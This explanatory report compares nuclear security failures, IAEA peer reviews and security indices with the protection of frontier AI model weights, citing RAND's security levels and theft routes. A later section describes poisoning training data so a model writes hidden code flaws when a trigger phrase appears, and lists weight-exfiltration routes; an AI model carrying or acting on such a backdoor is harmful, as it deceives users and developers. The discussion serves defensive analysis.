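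The IAEA's 2011 recommendations mention insiders, but NTI thinks they cover the subject too briefly. It wants the revised text to recommend formal, regularly reviewed programmes against insider threats, either nationally or at each site. More than two dozen countries have already endorsed a separate commitment on insider threats.

### Four failures

#### Luch, 1992

Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow, when he stole 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. He took it in amounts small enough to fall within the losses and measurement errors that the plant's accounts allowed for. Police found the uranium by chance, after arresting his acquaintances over stolen batteries.

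Material accounting failed here, and an invented example shows how. Suppose a plant processes 100 kg of uranium a month and can measure it to within 1 kg. If a worker removes 50 g each month, the loss is hidden by measurement error. Adding up the discrepancies over a year might reveal a pattern, but measurement errors accumulate too, and the worker has taken only 600 g. Better scales would have made Smirnov's method harder, as would a second person at the workbench and a radiation monitor at the exit, neither of which depends on the accounts. Vetting offered little protection against a trusted, long-serving employee.

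#### Pelindaba, 2007

In November 2007, four armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African site that stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The state-owned company that ran it said the attackers had disabled several layers of security, including an electrified fence, which suggests they had inside knowledge. Cameras recorded the men, but nobody was watching the screens. They spent about 45 minutes inside, entered the emergency control centre and shot a member of staff, who survived. They did not reach the uranium, and nobody has established what they wanted.

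Detection failed first, and the response could not begin without it. Stronger barriers would have made little difference, because few doors can withstand intruders who have 45 minutes to work undisturbed. The fence and the cameras were meant to be separate layers, but someone who knew how could disable the fence, and the cameras were useful only if a guard was watching the monitor.

#### Y-12, 2012

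Three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, entered the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee before dawn. According to Bunn and Sagan, the protesters passed four layers of fencing and set off several sensors. They then poured blood and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. No one came to check the alarms until the protesters had been there for some time. Heavily armed guards inside the building heard the hammering but thought it was construction work.

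The walls held, but the protesters had not brought explosives. The sensors also worked, but guards did not check the alarms. A new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check them had been broken for months. In the invented example above, if guards check only one alarm in ten, the fence sensor's effective detection rate falls from 50 to 5 per cent and the door sensor's from 80 to 8 per cent. The chance of timely detection drops from 0.9 to about 0.13, although both sensors perform as before.

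Y-12 also had a history of unreliable testing. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general found that the security contractor, Wackenhut, had cheated in mock attacks for years. Its managers told guards up to three weeks ahead how many attackers to expect and which buildings they would target. Several participants said that guards had disabled the sensors in their laser-tag gear so that hits would not register. The force received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. The cheating happened years before the protesters arrived and does not explain their success, but any calculation that relied on those scores would have been worthless.

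#### Doel 4, 2014

At Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, an insider drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine, which badly damaged it and shut the plant down for months. Investigators never identified the culprit. According to NTI, they discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria, but this does not show that either was involved in the sabotage.

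The controls on what authorised people could do failed, and so did the means of finding out afterwards who was responsible. Belgium responded by adding surveillance and requiring two or even three people to be present in more places. The graded approach may help explain these failures, since a turbine contains no nuclear fuel and its failure is mainly an expensive nuisance. Draining its oil may not even count as sabotage under the amended Convention, which requires a danger from radiation. Ranking targets this way is reasonable if the aim is to protect the public, but the employee who could reach the turbine unobserved might also have been able to reach something more dangerous.

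In all four cases, the attackers succeeded without overwhelming the guards. The method of detection, delay and response remains fairly sound despite these examples, because it would have predicted that the protection would fail if somebody had entered realistic figures. Obtaining realistic figures is harder than doing the calculation, especially for insiders, whose behaviour nobody can time.

### The evidence on insiders

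Bunn and Sagan studied security failures outside the nuclear industry because nuclear operators share so few of their own. They drew on a 2011 workshop and on failures in banks, casinos, drug companies, armies, intelligence agencies and among bodyguards. In most of their ten lessons, they warn against assumptions, such as that serious insider threats occur only in other organisations, that background checks will catch them, or that staff follow the rules. In one case, two Sikh bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, in 1984. She had kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, partly because removing them would have looked bad.

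The study also questions whether an insider has to mean harm, as the IAEA assumes in its definitions. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers at Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that security needed improving, in the hope of a reward. Checks for loyalty or links to terrorists would not have caught him.

A single conspiracy is enough to prove that conspiracies happen, but a collection of failures is poor evidence of how often they happen. The study does not compare these organisations with others that had the same weaknesses and suffered no theft, and most of its cases are not nuclear. The figure of 41 per cent for guards and an estimate that conspiracies made up about a tenth of the crimes both come from a RAND database published in 1990. Thieves who rob warehouses may differ from people who would steal uranium.

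Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that serious insider problems are relatively rare, and that nobody knows how much disgruntlement raises the chance of a nuclear theft. They recommend realistic tests but concede that these are very difficult to run, because a test proves little if staff know about it and could get someone shot if they don't.

They also advise managers to prepare for failure. After sabotage, restoring electricity quickly and keeping fuel under water limit the damage, just as they would after an accident. There is much less anyone can do about stolen uranium, because it could be anywhere once it has left the site.

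### What the incident figures count

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is the closest thing to a world total of such failures. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency considered 359 of them, nearly 8 per cent, likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use. It judged 68 per cent unlikely to be connected and could not determine the intent of the other 24 per cent. Only 14 per cent of all incidents involved nuclear material.

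Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 of the incidents. Almost 55 per cent of these occurred during authorised transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). The material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of the transport thefts, or roughly 240 of 400 cases, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

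These figures are somewhat reassuring. In 2024 the IAEA described most trafficking as "amateur" or opportunistic and said that no well-organised case had occurred for almost a decade, according to BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024). About 86 per cent of the incidents the agency links to trafficking or malicious use were trafficking, and the rest were scams and frauds, in which the seller may have had no nuclear material.

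But the database contains only what governments choose to report. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents, of which three were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use. Only 32 of the 145 participating states had reported any. The others may have had nothing to report, failed to notice a loss, or preferred not to mention it. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* classes a case as undetermined when the reporting state has not supplied enough information to judge it. The 24 per cent of cases in this group come to about 1,100 incidents, three times as many as those with a likely link to crime.

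A count of incidents is also a poor measure of danger, because a stolen industrial gauge and a stolen kilogram of weapons-grade uranium each add one to the total. The transport figures also can't show that a lorry is riskier than a storeroom without data on how much material each holds and for how long. The database is weakest on the kind of theft that succeeded at Luch, where Smirnov's 1.5 kg might never have been recorded if his acquaintances hadn't taken the batteries.

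The totals also don't show how a theft happened. Reactor operators share the lessons of accidents through bodies such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but in 2014 Bunn and Sagan found nothing comparable for security. They proposed that governments analyse their own incidents in depth and share as much as secrecy allows.

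## How a state reassures others without revealing its defences

It is hard to say how much reassurance a state can give while keeping its defences secret, because a worried neighbour and a thief would ask many of the same questions. In the invented example of the reactor's store, the door alarm is useful only if the guards can arrive in four minutes rather than six, so a neighbouring government would like to know how long they need. But if the operator announced that its guards needed six minutes, intruders would learn that only the fence alarm could bring the guards in time, and could put all their effort into getting past the fence unnoticed. If the operator announces nothing, the neighbour has to trust that the guards are fast enough, although uranium stolen from the store could be used to bomb its own capital.

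In principle, an expert whom both governments trusted could study the figures and publish only the result, for instance that the chance of timely detection is above 0.8. Even the result would reveal something, because once most sites had passed, a thief would look for the ones that had not. Governments would also have to agree on a pass mark, and the Convention on physical protection does not set one.

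States have settled for weaker forms of assurance. Some invite foreign experts and keep the findings confidential, so outsiders learn that a review took place but little about its result. Others publish their laws and the powers of their regulator, which shows what operators have to do but not whether they do it. Leaders make promises to one another and report on them later. Private organisations score states on the public evidence. A country reassures others most by giving up all its weapons-usable material, because none is left to steal and the country doesn't have to reveal anything about its guards. Few countries with a weapons programme or a large nuclear industry are willing to do that.

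### An advisory mission, step by step

The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) has offered confidential visits by foreign experts since 1995. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) traces the service to the many cases of nuclear smuggling in the early 1990s.

The IAEA can send a team only if a government writes to the agency's Division of Nuclear Security to ask for a mission. Under the *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the agency then appoints a staff member to organise the visit and, with the host's consent, a team leader. They travel to the country some months ahead to agree on which sites the team will visit, whom it will interview and how it will handle secrets.

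The host also chooses which of five modules to include, so it can leave out a subject it would rather not discuss, such as computer security. The other four modules cover the national system of law and regulation, a nuclear facility, transport, and radioactive sources such as those used in hospitals. A sixth module, on accounting for nuclear material, was in preparation in May 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025).

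The team usually has a leader and at least four experts, mostly officials from the nuclear authorities of other countries. The host sees each member's details in advance and can refuse anyone. All members sign a confidentiality undertaking. At least a month before the team arrives, the host sends it the country's laws and regulations and a general description of how the country organises security.

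The IAEA's *Overview of IPPAS* (2023), a set of slides for Japanese officials, gives a typical timetable. The experts spend the first Monday and Tuesday questioning the authorities. They travel to a nuclear facility on Wednesday, look round it that day and on Thursday, and travel back on Friday. They spend most of the second week writing. On this timetable they see the facility for less than two of the fourteen days, though some teams visit more than one site.

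The experts compare what they have read, heard and seen with the Convention, its Amendment and the agency's own guidance. If the host falls short of these documents, they make a recommendation, for example that the regulator should hire more staff or that a power plant should base its protection plan on the design basis threat. They can also make suggestions drawn from practice elsewhere, such as unannounced inspections. Finally, they note anything the host does unusually well, so that other countries can copy it.

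The missions do not give a pass or a fail. The guidelines describe a mission as neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit, and acknowledge that a team may lack the time or the secret information to judge whether a site's protection would work. Their examples of such information are the design basis threat, how long barriers delay intruders, and how long guards take to respond. The outcome at the reactor's store depended on these figures. Without them, an expert can establish that the operator tests its guards but not whether the guards arrive in four minutes or six.

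National officials read and comment on a draft before the team leaves. The final report follows about two months later, according to the IAEA's 2023 brochure *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. The agency gives one copy to the host, keeps the other marked "highly confidential", and shows no part of the report to anyone else without the host's permission. It also destroys the team's sensitive notes or returns them.

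The host then decides whether to take the advice. It can ask the agency for training, better equipment or help drafting laws, and it can request a follow-up mission after three or four years to check on progress. Of the first hundred missions, 22 were follow-ups.

### Three decades of missions

Bulgaria and Slovenia received the first missions in 1996, and Zambia received the hundredth in 2023. By then 60 countries had taken part. According to IAEA figures, 60 of the first hundred missions went to Europe, 18 to Asia and the Pacific, 11 to Africa, nine to Latin America and the Caribbean, and two to North America. The latest, to Pakistan in autumn 2026, was the 112th.

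The service has hardly grown in the past ten years. Nilsson and colleagues counted 74 missions up to October 2016, or about 3.6 a year, and another 38 have followed since, or 3.8 a year. They estimated that about twenty a year were needed to visit every country with a nuclear programme roughly every five years, and those with only strong radioactive sources less often. At the present rate, the 56 countries they counted as having nuclear programmes would each wait about fifteen years for a visit, even if no other country received one. Nilsson and colleagues partly blamed a shortage of qualified experts, whom nobody certifies.

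Because the missions are voluntary, they miss some of the countries that others worry about most. Britain, France, the United States and China have all hosted one, but Russia, India, Israel and North Korea do not appear in the agency's list of the first hundred missions. Other countries have hosted several. Romania hosted its fourth in 2024, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and the Netherlands hosted its fifth in 2023.

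Host states tend to praise the visits, but few give examples of improvements that an outsider could check. Finland offers one of the better examples. The head of its nuclear regulator, Petteri Tiippana, wrote in the agency's brochure that the government was using the findings of a 2022 mission as it rewrote its Nuclear Energy Act.

Japan's experience is less reassuring. A team visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power plant in 2018. In 2021 the Japanese regulator barred the plant's owner from moving fuel there because intruder sensors had failed and an employee had entered the control room using a colleague's pass. The ban kept the reactors shut. The team could not have seen failures that happened after it left, and a later mission reviewed what the plant had done since 2018, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But a neighbouring state that relied on the first visit would have been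 wrong about the plant's security within about two years.

### Karachi, autumn 2026

The mission to Pakistan, the country's first, lasted from 28 September to 9 October 2026. Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026) lists a team of seven, led by Khammar Mrabit, a former head of Morocco's nuclear regulator. The others were experts from China, Romania, Russia and Slovakia, and two IAEA staff members. The team met officials from Pakistan's nuclear regulator and atomic energy commission, reviewed the country's nuclear security laws and regulations, and visited one site, a power plant in Karachi that closed in 2021. Workers are dismantling the plant and storing its used fuel.

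The agency announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime", that the facility its team visited had implemented it appropriately, and that the team had made recommendations. The agency did not publish them, as ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026) pointed out.

The United States (IAEA, 2024) and Japan (Nuclear Engineering International), two other recent hosts, received nearly the same public assessment.

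| Host | Leader's country | Other experts' countries | Site visited | Public verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Canada | Argentina, Australia, Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland, United Kingdom | A research facility at Sandia National Laboratories | "Robust" |
| Japan, 2024 | United States | Belgium, Canada, Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Netherlands, Spain, United States | Mihama power plant | "Robust" |
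| Pakistan, 2026 | Morocco | China, Romania, Russia, Slovakia | Closed power plant in Karachi | "Robust" |

All three countries may deserve the word. But an outsider cannot tell from it whether Pakistan's guards are better or worse than Japan's, or whether the agency would ever publicly use a less flattering word about a government that had invited it. The agency's recommendations would be far more informative, but it published none of them for any of the three.

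The choice of experts matters too. India has more reason than most countries to worry about uranium going missing in Pakistan, but the team that visited Pakistan included no Indians. The team that visited the United States included no Russians or Chinese. Three missions are too few to prove a pattern, but a host that can refuse any expert seems unlikely to admit one from its main rival. The people who learn most from a mission therefore tend to come from countries that were already less worried, and they have promised to keep what they learn confidential.

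A vague verdict is also easy to exaggerate. BolNews' *Pakistan's Nuclear Security* quotes the chairman of the Pakistani regulator as saying that the experts' insights "validate our robust physical protection measures". Rediff's headline, *IAEA clean chit [clean bill of health] for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026), goes much further, although the team had looked at laws and a closed civilian plant. Pakistan has about 170 nuclear warheads, according to an estimate that ABC Color cites, and the Convention does not apply to them.

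### What a host can safely publish

Nilsson and colleagues thought governments were keeping too much of these reports secret. In their view, most of what a team learns about a national system is not confidential, because it concerns laws, responsibilities and the regulator's procedures. Findings about a particular facility are more sensitive, so a government could publish the national part and withhold the rest. They proposed a template to help governments do this.

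The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published national findings by 2016. The Dutch government still publishes some of its results, and in March 2024 it posted Rijksoverheid's *Summary 2023 IPPAS-mission in The Netherlands* (2024) on its website. The IAEA team visited three facilities and, according to the summary, credited the country with "steady and continuous improvements in many areas". An earlier IAEA report on the Netherlands is also public, although its pages are still marked "highly confidential" and carry an instruction to hand it over only in exchange for a signature. It includes a section on how the Dutch responded to advice from previous missions.

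A neighbouring state learns more from that section than from further praise. If one team recommends that a regulator hire more inspectors and the next team finds that it hasn't, outsiders learn something about the government without learning anything useful about a site's physical defences. A government may still hesitate to publish a list of unfixed problems, since it is embarrassing and could show an attacker where the regulator is weak. The government can wait to publish each problem until it has fixed it, but then outsiders learn about the problems only after they no longer matter.

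The agency shares another part of the findings without naming the host. In 2016 it set up a database of good practices from the missions, which held 532 entries by 2021. Only government-nominated contacts can use it, but the 2023 brochure contains a hundred edited examples. One operator promptly disables the passes of staff on sick leave. Another sends guards round the plant with workers so that the guards know what normal conditions look like. A third gave its employees packs of playing cards with 52 tips on safety and security.

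These good practices are useful to other operators, but they only describe successes. An operator would not learn from them how employees elsewhere had defeated an exit monitor. The agency could publish common weaknesses in the same anonymous form, as Nilsson and colleagues in effect proposed when they asked for findings and recommendations that no reader could trace to a country. It would have to be careful with rare types of facility, because a reader who knows that only two countries have one can guess which of them the finding concerns.

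### Four summits

Between 2010 and 2016, presidents and prime ministers put pressure on governments that would rather have spent their money on something else, which an advisory service cannot do. Barack Obama had promised in Prague in April 2009 to lead an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years. He invited other leaders to a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, and further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Forty-seven countries took part in the first summit and more than fifty in each of the others, most represented by their leader.

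Because leaders attended the summits, officials had a deadline and a reason to meet it. A president appearing beside fifty others needed something to announce, so ministries had to deal with treaties or uranium shipments they had left waiting for years. At the first summit, countries made individual pledges, which diplomats called house gifts, and at later summits they reported on what they had done. Governments wrote these public reports themselves, and no inspector checked them. A government could leave out an awkward promise, though other delegations might notice.

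The summits also issued communiqués, which were cautious because every participant had to accept them. From 2012, groups of states that wanted to go further signed joint statements, known as gift baskets, on subjects such as transport, insider threats and radioactive sources. A country that disliked a proposal could stay out but could not stop the others. This is a sensible way to make progress without consensus, although the countries that sign are often those that least need the commitments.

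The most ambitious gift basket came from the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States in 2014. Thirty-five countries promised to meet the intent of the IAEA's main security recommendations, assess their own arrangements, invite periodic peer reviews, act on the results, and ensure that the people responsible for security were competent. The IAEA published the text as information circular INFCIRC/869, and any other member of the agency can join the pledge. The pledge is political and unenforceable, but it fills part of the gap that the amended Convention leaves. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were not among the 35, though China and India joined in 2016.

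#### How much did the summits achieve?

Obama said in 2016 that the effort had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. He said this came to more than 3.8 tonnes, enough for over 150 weapons at about 25 kg each (the IAEA's significant quantity). His government said that fourteen countries and Taiwan had given up all their material. Membership of the Amendment rose from fewer than forty states at the start of 2010 to the 102 it needed to enter into force in 2016.

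Not all of this resulted from the summits. American engineers had been converting research reactors to less enriched fuel since 1978, and American and Russian specialists had spent years returning Soviet-supplied uranium to Russia before Obama took office. Romania and Libya gave up the last of their highly enriched uranium in 2009, before the first summit. Some of the later shipments would surely have gone ahead without the summits, because the money, casks and agreements were already in place.

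The timing is the best evidence that the summits made a difference. Ukraine had long been reluctant to give up its highly enriched uranium. At the 2010 summit it promised to remove all of it by the next one, and the last shipment left in March 2012, a few days before leaders met in Seoul. States also hurried to ratify the Amendment around the time of the final summit. If a country ratified in 2016 instead of 2018, it did so only two years sooner, but the Amendment could not take effect for any country until enough had ratified.

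The summits probably sped up many measures that governments had already accepted in principle, but changed fewer decisions outright. They did much less about military stocks, which hold most of the world's weapons-usable material.

#### What went wrong

Russia, which has more highly enriched uranium than any other country, stayed away from the 2016 summit. It had announced this in late 2014, after annexing Crimea, and complained that a select group of states was trying to direct the work of international organisations. The timing suggests that its wider quarrel with the West was a large part of the reason. But the complaint had some merit. The hosts had invited about fifty countries, while the IAEA had nearly 170 members, many of which saw no reason to adopt promises they had not helped write. Iran and North Korea were never invited.

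Having fewer countries at the summits made agreement easier, but it caused a problem after the last one, when participants handed much of the work to the IAEA and its other members had a say. Ministers met in Vienna in December 2016 and adopted a declaration that reaffirmed national responsibility and encouraged voluntary measures. It contained nothing as firm as the promise in INFCIRC/869 to invite regular reviews. The agency's 2024 conference produced no ministerial declaration. Officials from interested countries still meet in a contact group, but unlike a president preparing a speech, they cannot make their treasuries find the money.

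The unchanged pace of advisory missions is further evidence of this. More than thirty countries promised in 2014 to invite periodic reviews. If each had hosted a mission every five years, they alone would have needed seven a year, but all countries together have invited fewer than four a year since 2016. A few of the countries that made the promise have kept it well.

### Scoring countries on public evidence

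The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) assesses countries without needing their invitation. Since 2012 it has published the Nuclear Security Index, which uses research by the Economist Group to rank countries on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. One ranking assesses protection against theft in countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. Another assesses protection against sabotage in countries with power reactors or other facilities whose destruction could release dangerous radiation. NTI also scores countries without weapons-usable material on their support for global nuclear security efforts.

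The researchers use laws, regulations, treaty records and other public documents to answer a long list of questions, such as whether operators have to vet their staff, whether regulations require tests of the guards, and whether the country has ratified the Amendment or invited a peer review. Governments can check and correct the answers. NTI then weights the answers, with advice from an expert panel, and turns them into a score out of 100. The theft score also depends on how much material a country has, how many sites hold it, and how corrupt or unstable the country is.

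The number of countries that qualify for the theft ranking fell from 32 in the first edition to 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, and it was still 22 in 2023. Removing uranium evidently became harder once the countries willing to give it up had done so.

In the 2023 edition, NTI concluded that conditions in countries with weapons-usable material were getting worse for the first time since the index began. Eight of the 22 countries had increased their stocks: Britain, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea and Pakistan. Australia ranked best for security against theft, as in every earlier edition, and North Korea ranked last. Because the index measures risk rather than protection alone, a country that produces more plutonium loses points even if its guards are as good as before, and one with unstable politics loses them however well it runs its stores.

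The main objection to the index is that it rewards rules more than performance. NTI acknowledges that it does not visit sites. The first edition appeared in January 2012, six months before the break-in at Y-12. The United States had detailed rules on alarms and guards, which any scorer would have given it marks for, and no public document would have shown that the cameras were broken. The earlier cheating on guard tests at Y-12 is an even better example, because the site was holding the tests that the rules required.

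The index can also underrate a country that guards its plutonium very well but publishes almost nothing about how, because the researchers cannot find answers to many of their questions. To some extent, then, the index measures openness. NTI might fairly reply that neighbours are entitled to some openness, and that a ranking gives governments a reason to publish rules that would not help a thief. Rules matter as well, since a guard force that nobody is required to test will probably go untested.

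Like the NTI index, the Japanese website Hiroshima for Peace grades countries on nuclear security, along with disarmament and non-proliferation. It once gave the Netherlands 29 out of 38 points for security and noted that it was one of the few countries to have published part of an advisory report. Both give countries credit for inviting a review, but they usually can't score what the reviewers found, because the best evidence on how a country protects its material is in a report that only the host country and the IAEA have read.

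The obvious test of whether countries with high scores lose less material requires a reliable count of thefts, which the IAEA's incident database cannot supply.

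## What it takes to steal, leak or sabotage an AI model

Like reactor operators, developers of frontier AI models must guard against thieves, saboteurs, and employees who might help either. Thieves mostly want the files that contain the model's weights. RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while the computing needed to run such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Both models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains why anyone would steal weights. A thief can also use the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

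Besides the weights and enough computers, a thief needs the model's architecture, the plan of the calculations that use the weights. RAND concentrates on the weights because the architecture is harder to protect. An engineer can memorize it, many employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

### Theft and sabotage when the target is a file

Copying a model's weights without permission is the closest equivalent to stealing uranium, but the developer still has the original, so an inventory check would show nothing missing.

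In a leak, somebody who already has access to the weights passes them on or publishes them. The nuclear version would be embezzlement, which the Convention on physical protection treats as a crime alongside theft. Unlike embezzled uranium, which can be handed over only once, leaked weights can be supplied to everyone with an internet connection. In 2024 RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of the company's models. Both developers had already given the weights to people outside the company, beyond the protection of their own guards and passwords.

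Tampering with a model corresponds to sabotaging a nuclear plant. A saboteur could change the weights directly, or slip material into the training data to teach the model something its developer never intended. The model might then make more mistakes, or it might behave normally until a certain phrase appears in a request, and then write computer code with a hidden flaw. The closest of the nuclear cases is the virus at Lithuania's Ignalina plant. A developer could sell a corrupted model for months without noticing, whereas staff at a reactor would soon notice a wrecked pump.

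Altered weights are easier to detect than corrupted training data. When training ends, the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weight files. Changing even one number in the files changes the fingerprint, so the developer can check for tampering by computing it again later and comparing the two. This check doesn't catch corrupted training data, because the model was already faulty when the developer computed the first fingerprint. Developers also collect much of their data from public websites, so a saboteur may not need to enter the developer's building or network.

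A saboteur can also damage the computers. This would be like the sabotage at Doel 4, where draining the turbine oil cost a lot of money but released no radiation.

Stealing access to a model is less serious than any of these, and is more like stealing a power station's electricity than its fuel. Criminals sell stolen logins for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to a Financial Times report relayed in LB.ua's *FT* (2026). Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. The buyer can use the model, but the developer keeps the weights and can still monitor or close the account.

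### Data centres under attack

Drones and missiles hit several data centres in 2026. In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The strikes disrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data that was stored only at two of the sites, but most customers had recovered from backups or surviving copies.

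A Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv on 23 September. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article by Stokel-Walker, reports that the attack affected only about one in twenty of the owner's customers because the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the drones completely disabled several modules at the largest, a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the Yandex sites housed supercomputers with American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace.

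These were military attacks in wartime, and the Convention on physical protection would not govern a similar attack on a reactor. They do show that a data center may be harder to replace than the weights stored in it, because a developer with a backup can restore weights within hours or days but may wait much longer for chips and a building.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most industry standards for data-centre security focus on restricting physical access. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation equipment and install radar to detect drones. But aviation law usually forbids them from jamming a drone's signals or shooting it down without official permission. The state has to deal with attackers too strong for the operator, as it does at a reactor.

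Backups also make theft easier. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one route for theft, and recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely controlled systems. A developer that stores copies in five countries would still have the weights if a missile destroyed one site, but a thief would need to get into only the least secure site. This trade-off rarely arises with uranium, because it can't be copied.

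### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 report introduced the security levels that people in AI policy now use. It lists 38 ways of stealing weights, sorted into nine groups.

| Group | Number of routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in outdated software |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving access |
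| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden weakness in the system that checks identities |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy |
| Routes specific to AI | 5 | Distillation, or training another model on the outputs |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment from a supplier |
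| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these attacks are familiar to anyone who protects a bank or a ministry. A developer that defends well against one group of them is still exposed to the other eight, since a strong password, for example, does not stop a bribed technician.

The researchers included a route if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. They also included some routes on the word of experts, if most of those who commented thought a new method would probably work or if several said they knew of secret cases. Of the 32 people they interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, six were government specialists in information security, and only two were experts on insider threats.

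They then scored each route from 1 to 5 by how likely a given class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic protection. The scores don't account for repeated attempts. If each operation had a 5 per cent chance of success, attackers who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20).

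RAND used the scores to help decide which protective measures belong at each of its five levels:

| Level | Attackers that the protection should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
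| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world |

Each security level includes the measures of those below it. At SL1 a developer uses ordinary commercial security products and trains new staff. At SL2 it keeps weights only on servers, logs all sensitive actions and pays outsiders to test its defences. At SL3 fewer people can access the weights, and they must do so through software designed to prevent copying. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and a second, independent layer of security should hold if the first fails. SL4 adds isolated storage and equipment that limits how fast data can leave.

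### A design basis threat that the operator chooses

RAND's attacker classes, like a design basis threat, give engineers a definite opponent to plan against. But a government sets the design basis threat, whereas RAND published five classes and left developers to choose which to defend against.

RAND's scale also extends to the world's strongest intelligence services, which a nuclear operator would not have to handle alone. The report covers only what developers can do and leaves out government action. That is understandable in a guide for companies, but companies would need the most help from governments against these attackers.

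RAND's levels set out increasingly strict protection against different attackers, but a graded approach also needs a way to decide which models require which level. Developers have no equivalent of the table of nuclear material categories for judging how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and RAND described the assessment of large-scale risks from models as a "nascent field". Some developers have published policies that match dangerous abilities to security requirements, but each company decides for itself how to match them.

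RAND also introduces insiders surprisingly late, in its third class of attackers, although a design basis threat normally includes them. It put them there because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a criminal syndicate. As a result, a developer at SL2 has made no specific allowance for a dishonest employee. Yet RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level, and the record of nuclear thefts supports this.

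The largest omission from RAND's 2024 framework is sabotage, since it covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights. The framework acknowledges that a model's integrity matters but leaves out routes such as corrupting the training data. Some measures, such as limiting who can reach the weights, would help against both theft and sabotage. But a developer that prevented all theft could still train its model on tampered data.

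The evidence behind the levels is also weaker than a reactor operator's timed tests of guards and doors. RAND roughly averaged expert opinions, and the experts disagreed more about state attackers than about weaker ones. RAND warned that its scores may be too low because states keep most of their successful operations secret. The boundary between SL3 and SL4 is therefore an informed guess.

### How a traffic limit buys time

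A thief can send files out of a building much faster than they could carry out uranium, but frontier model weights are large, and developers can use their size to slow the theft. RAND assumed that these models take up terabytes of storage and would get larger.

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief needs about 27 minutes to copy them. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days. The last column below assumes that the security team notices the transfer and stops it six hours after it begins.

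| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | All |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 13.5% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 1.35% |

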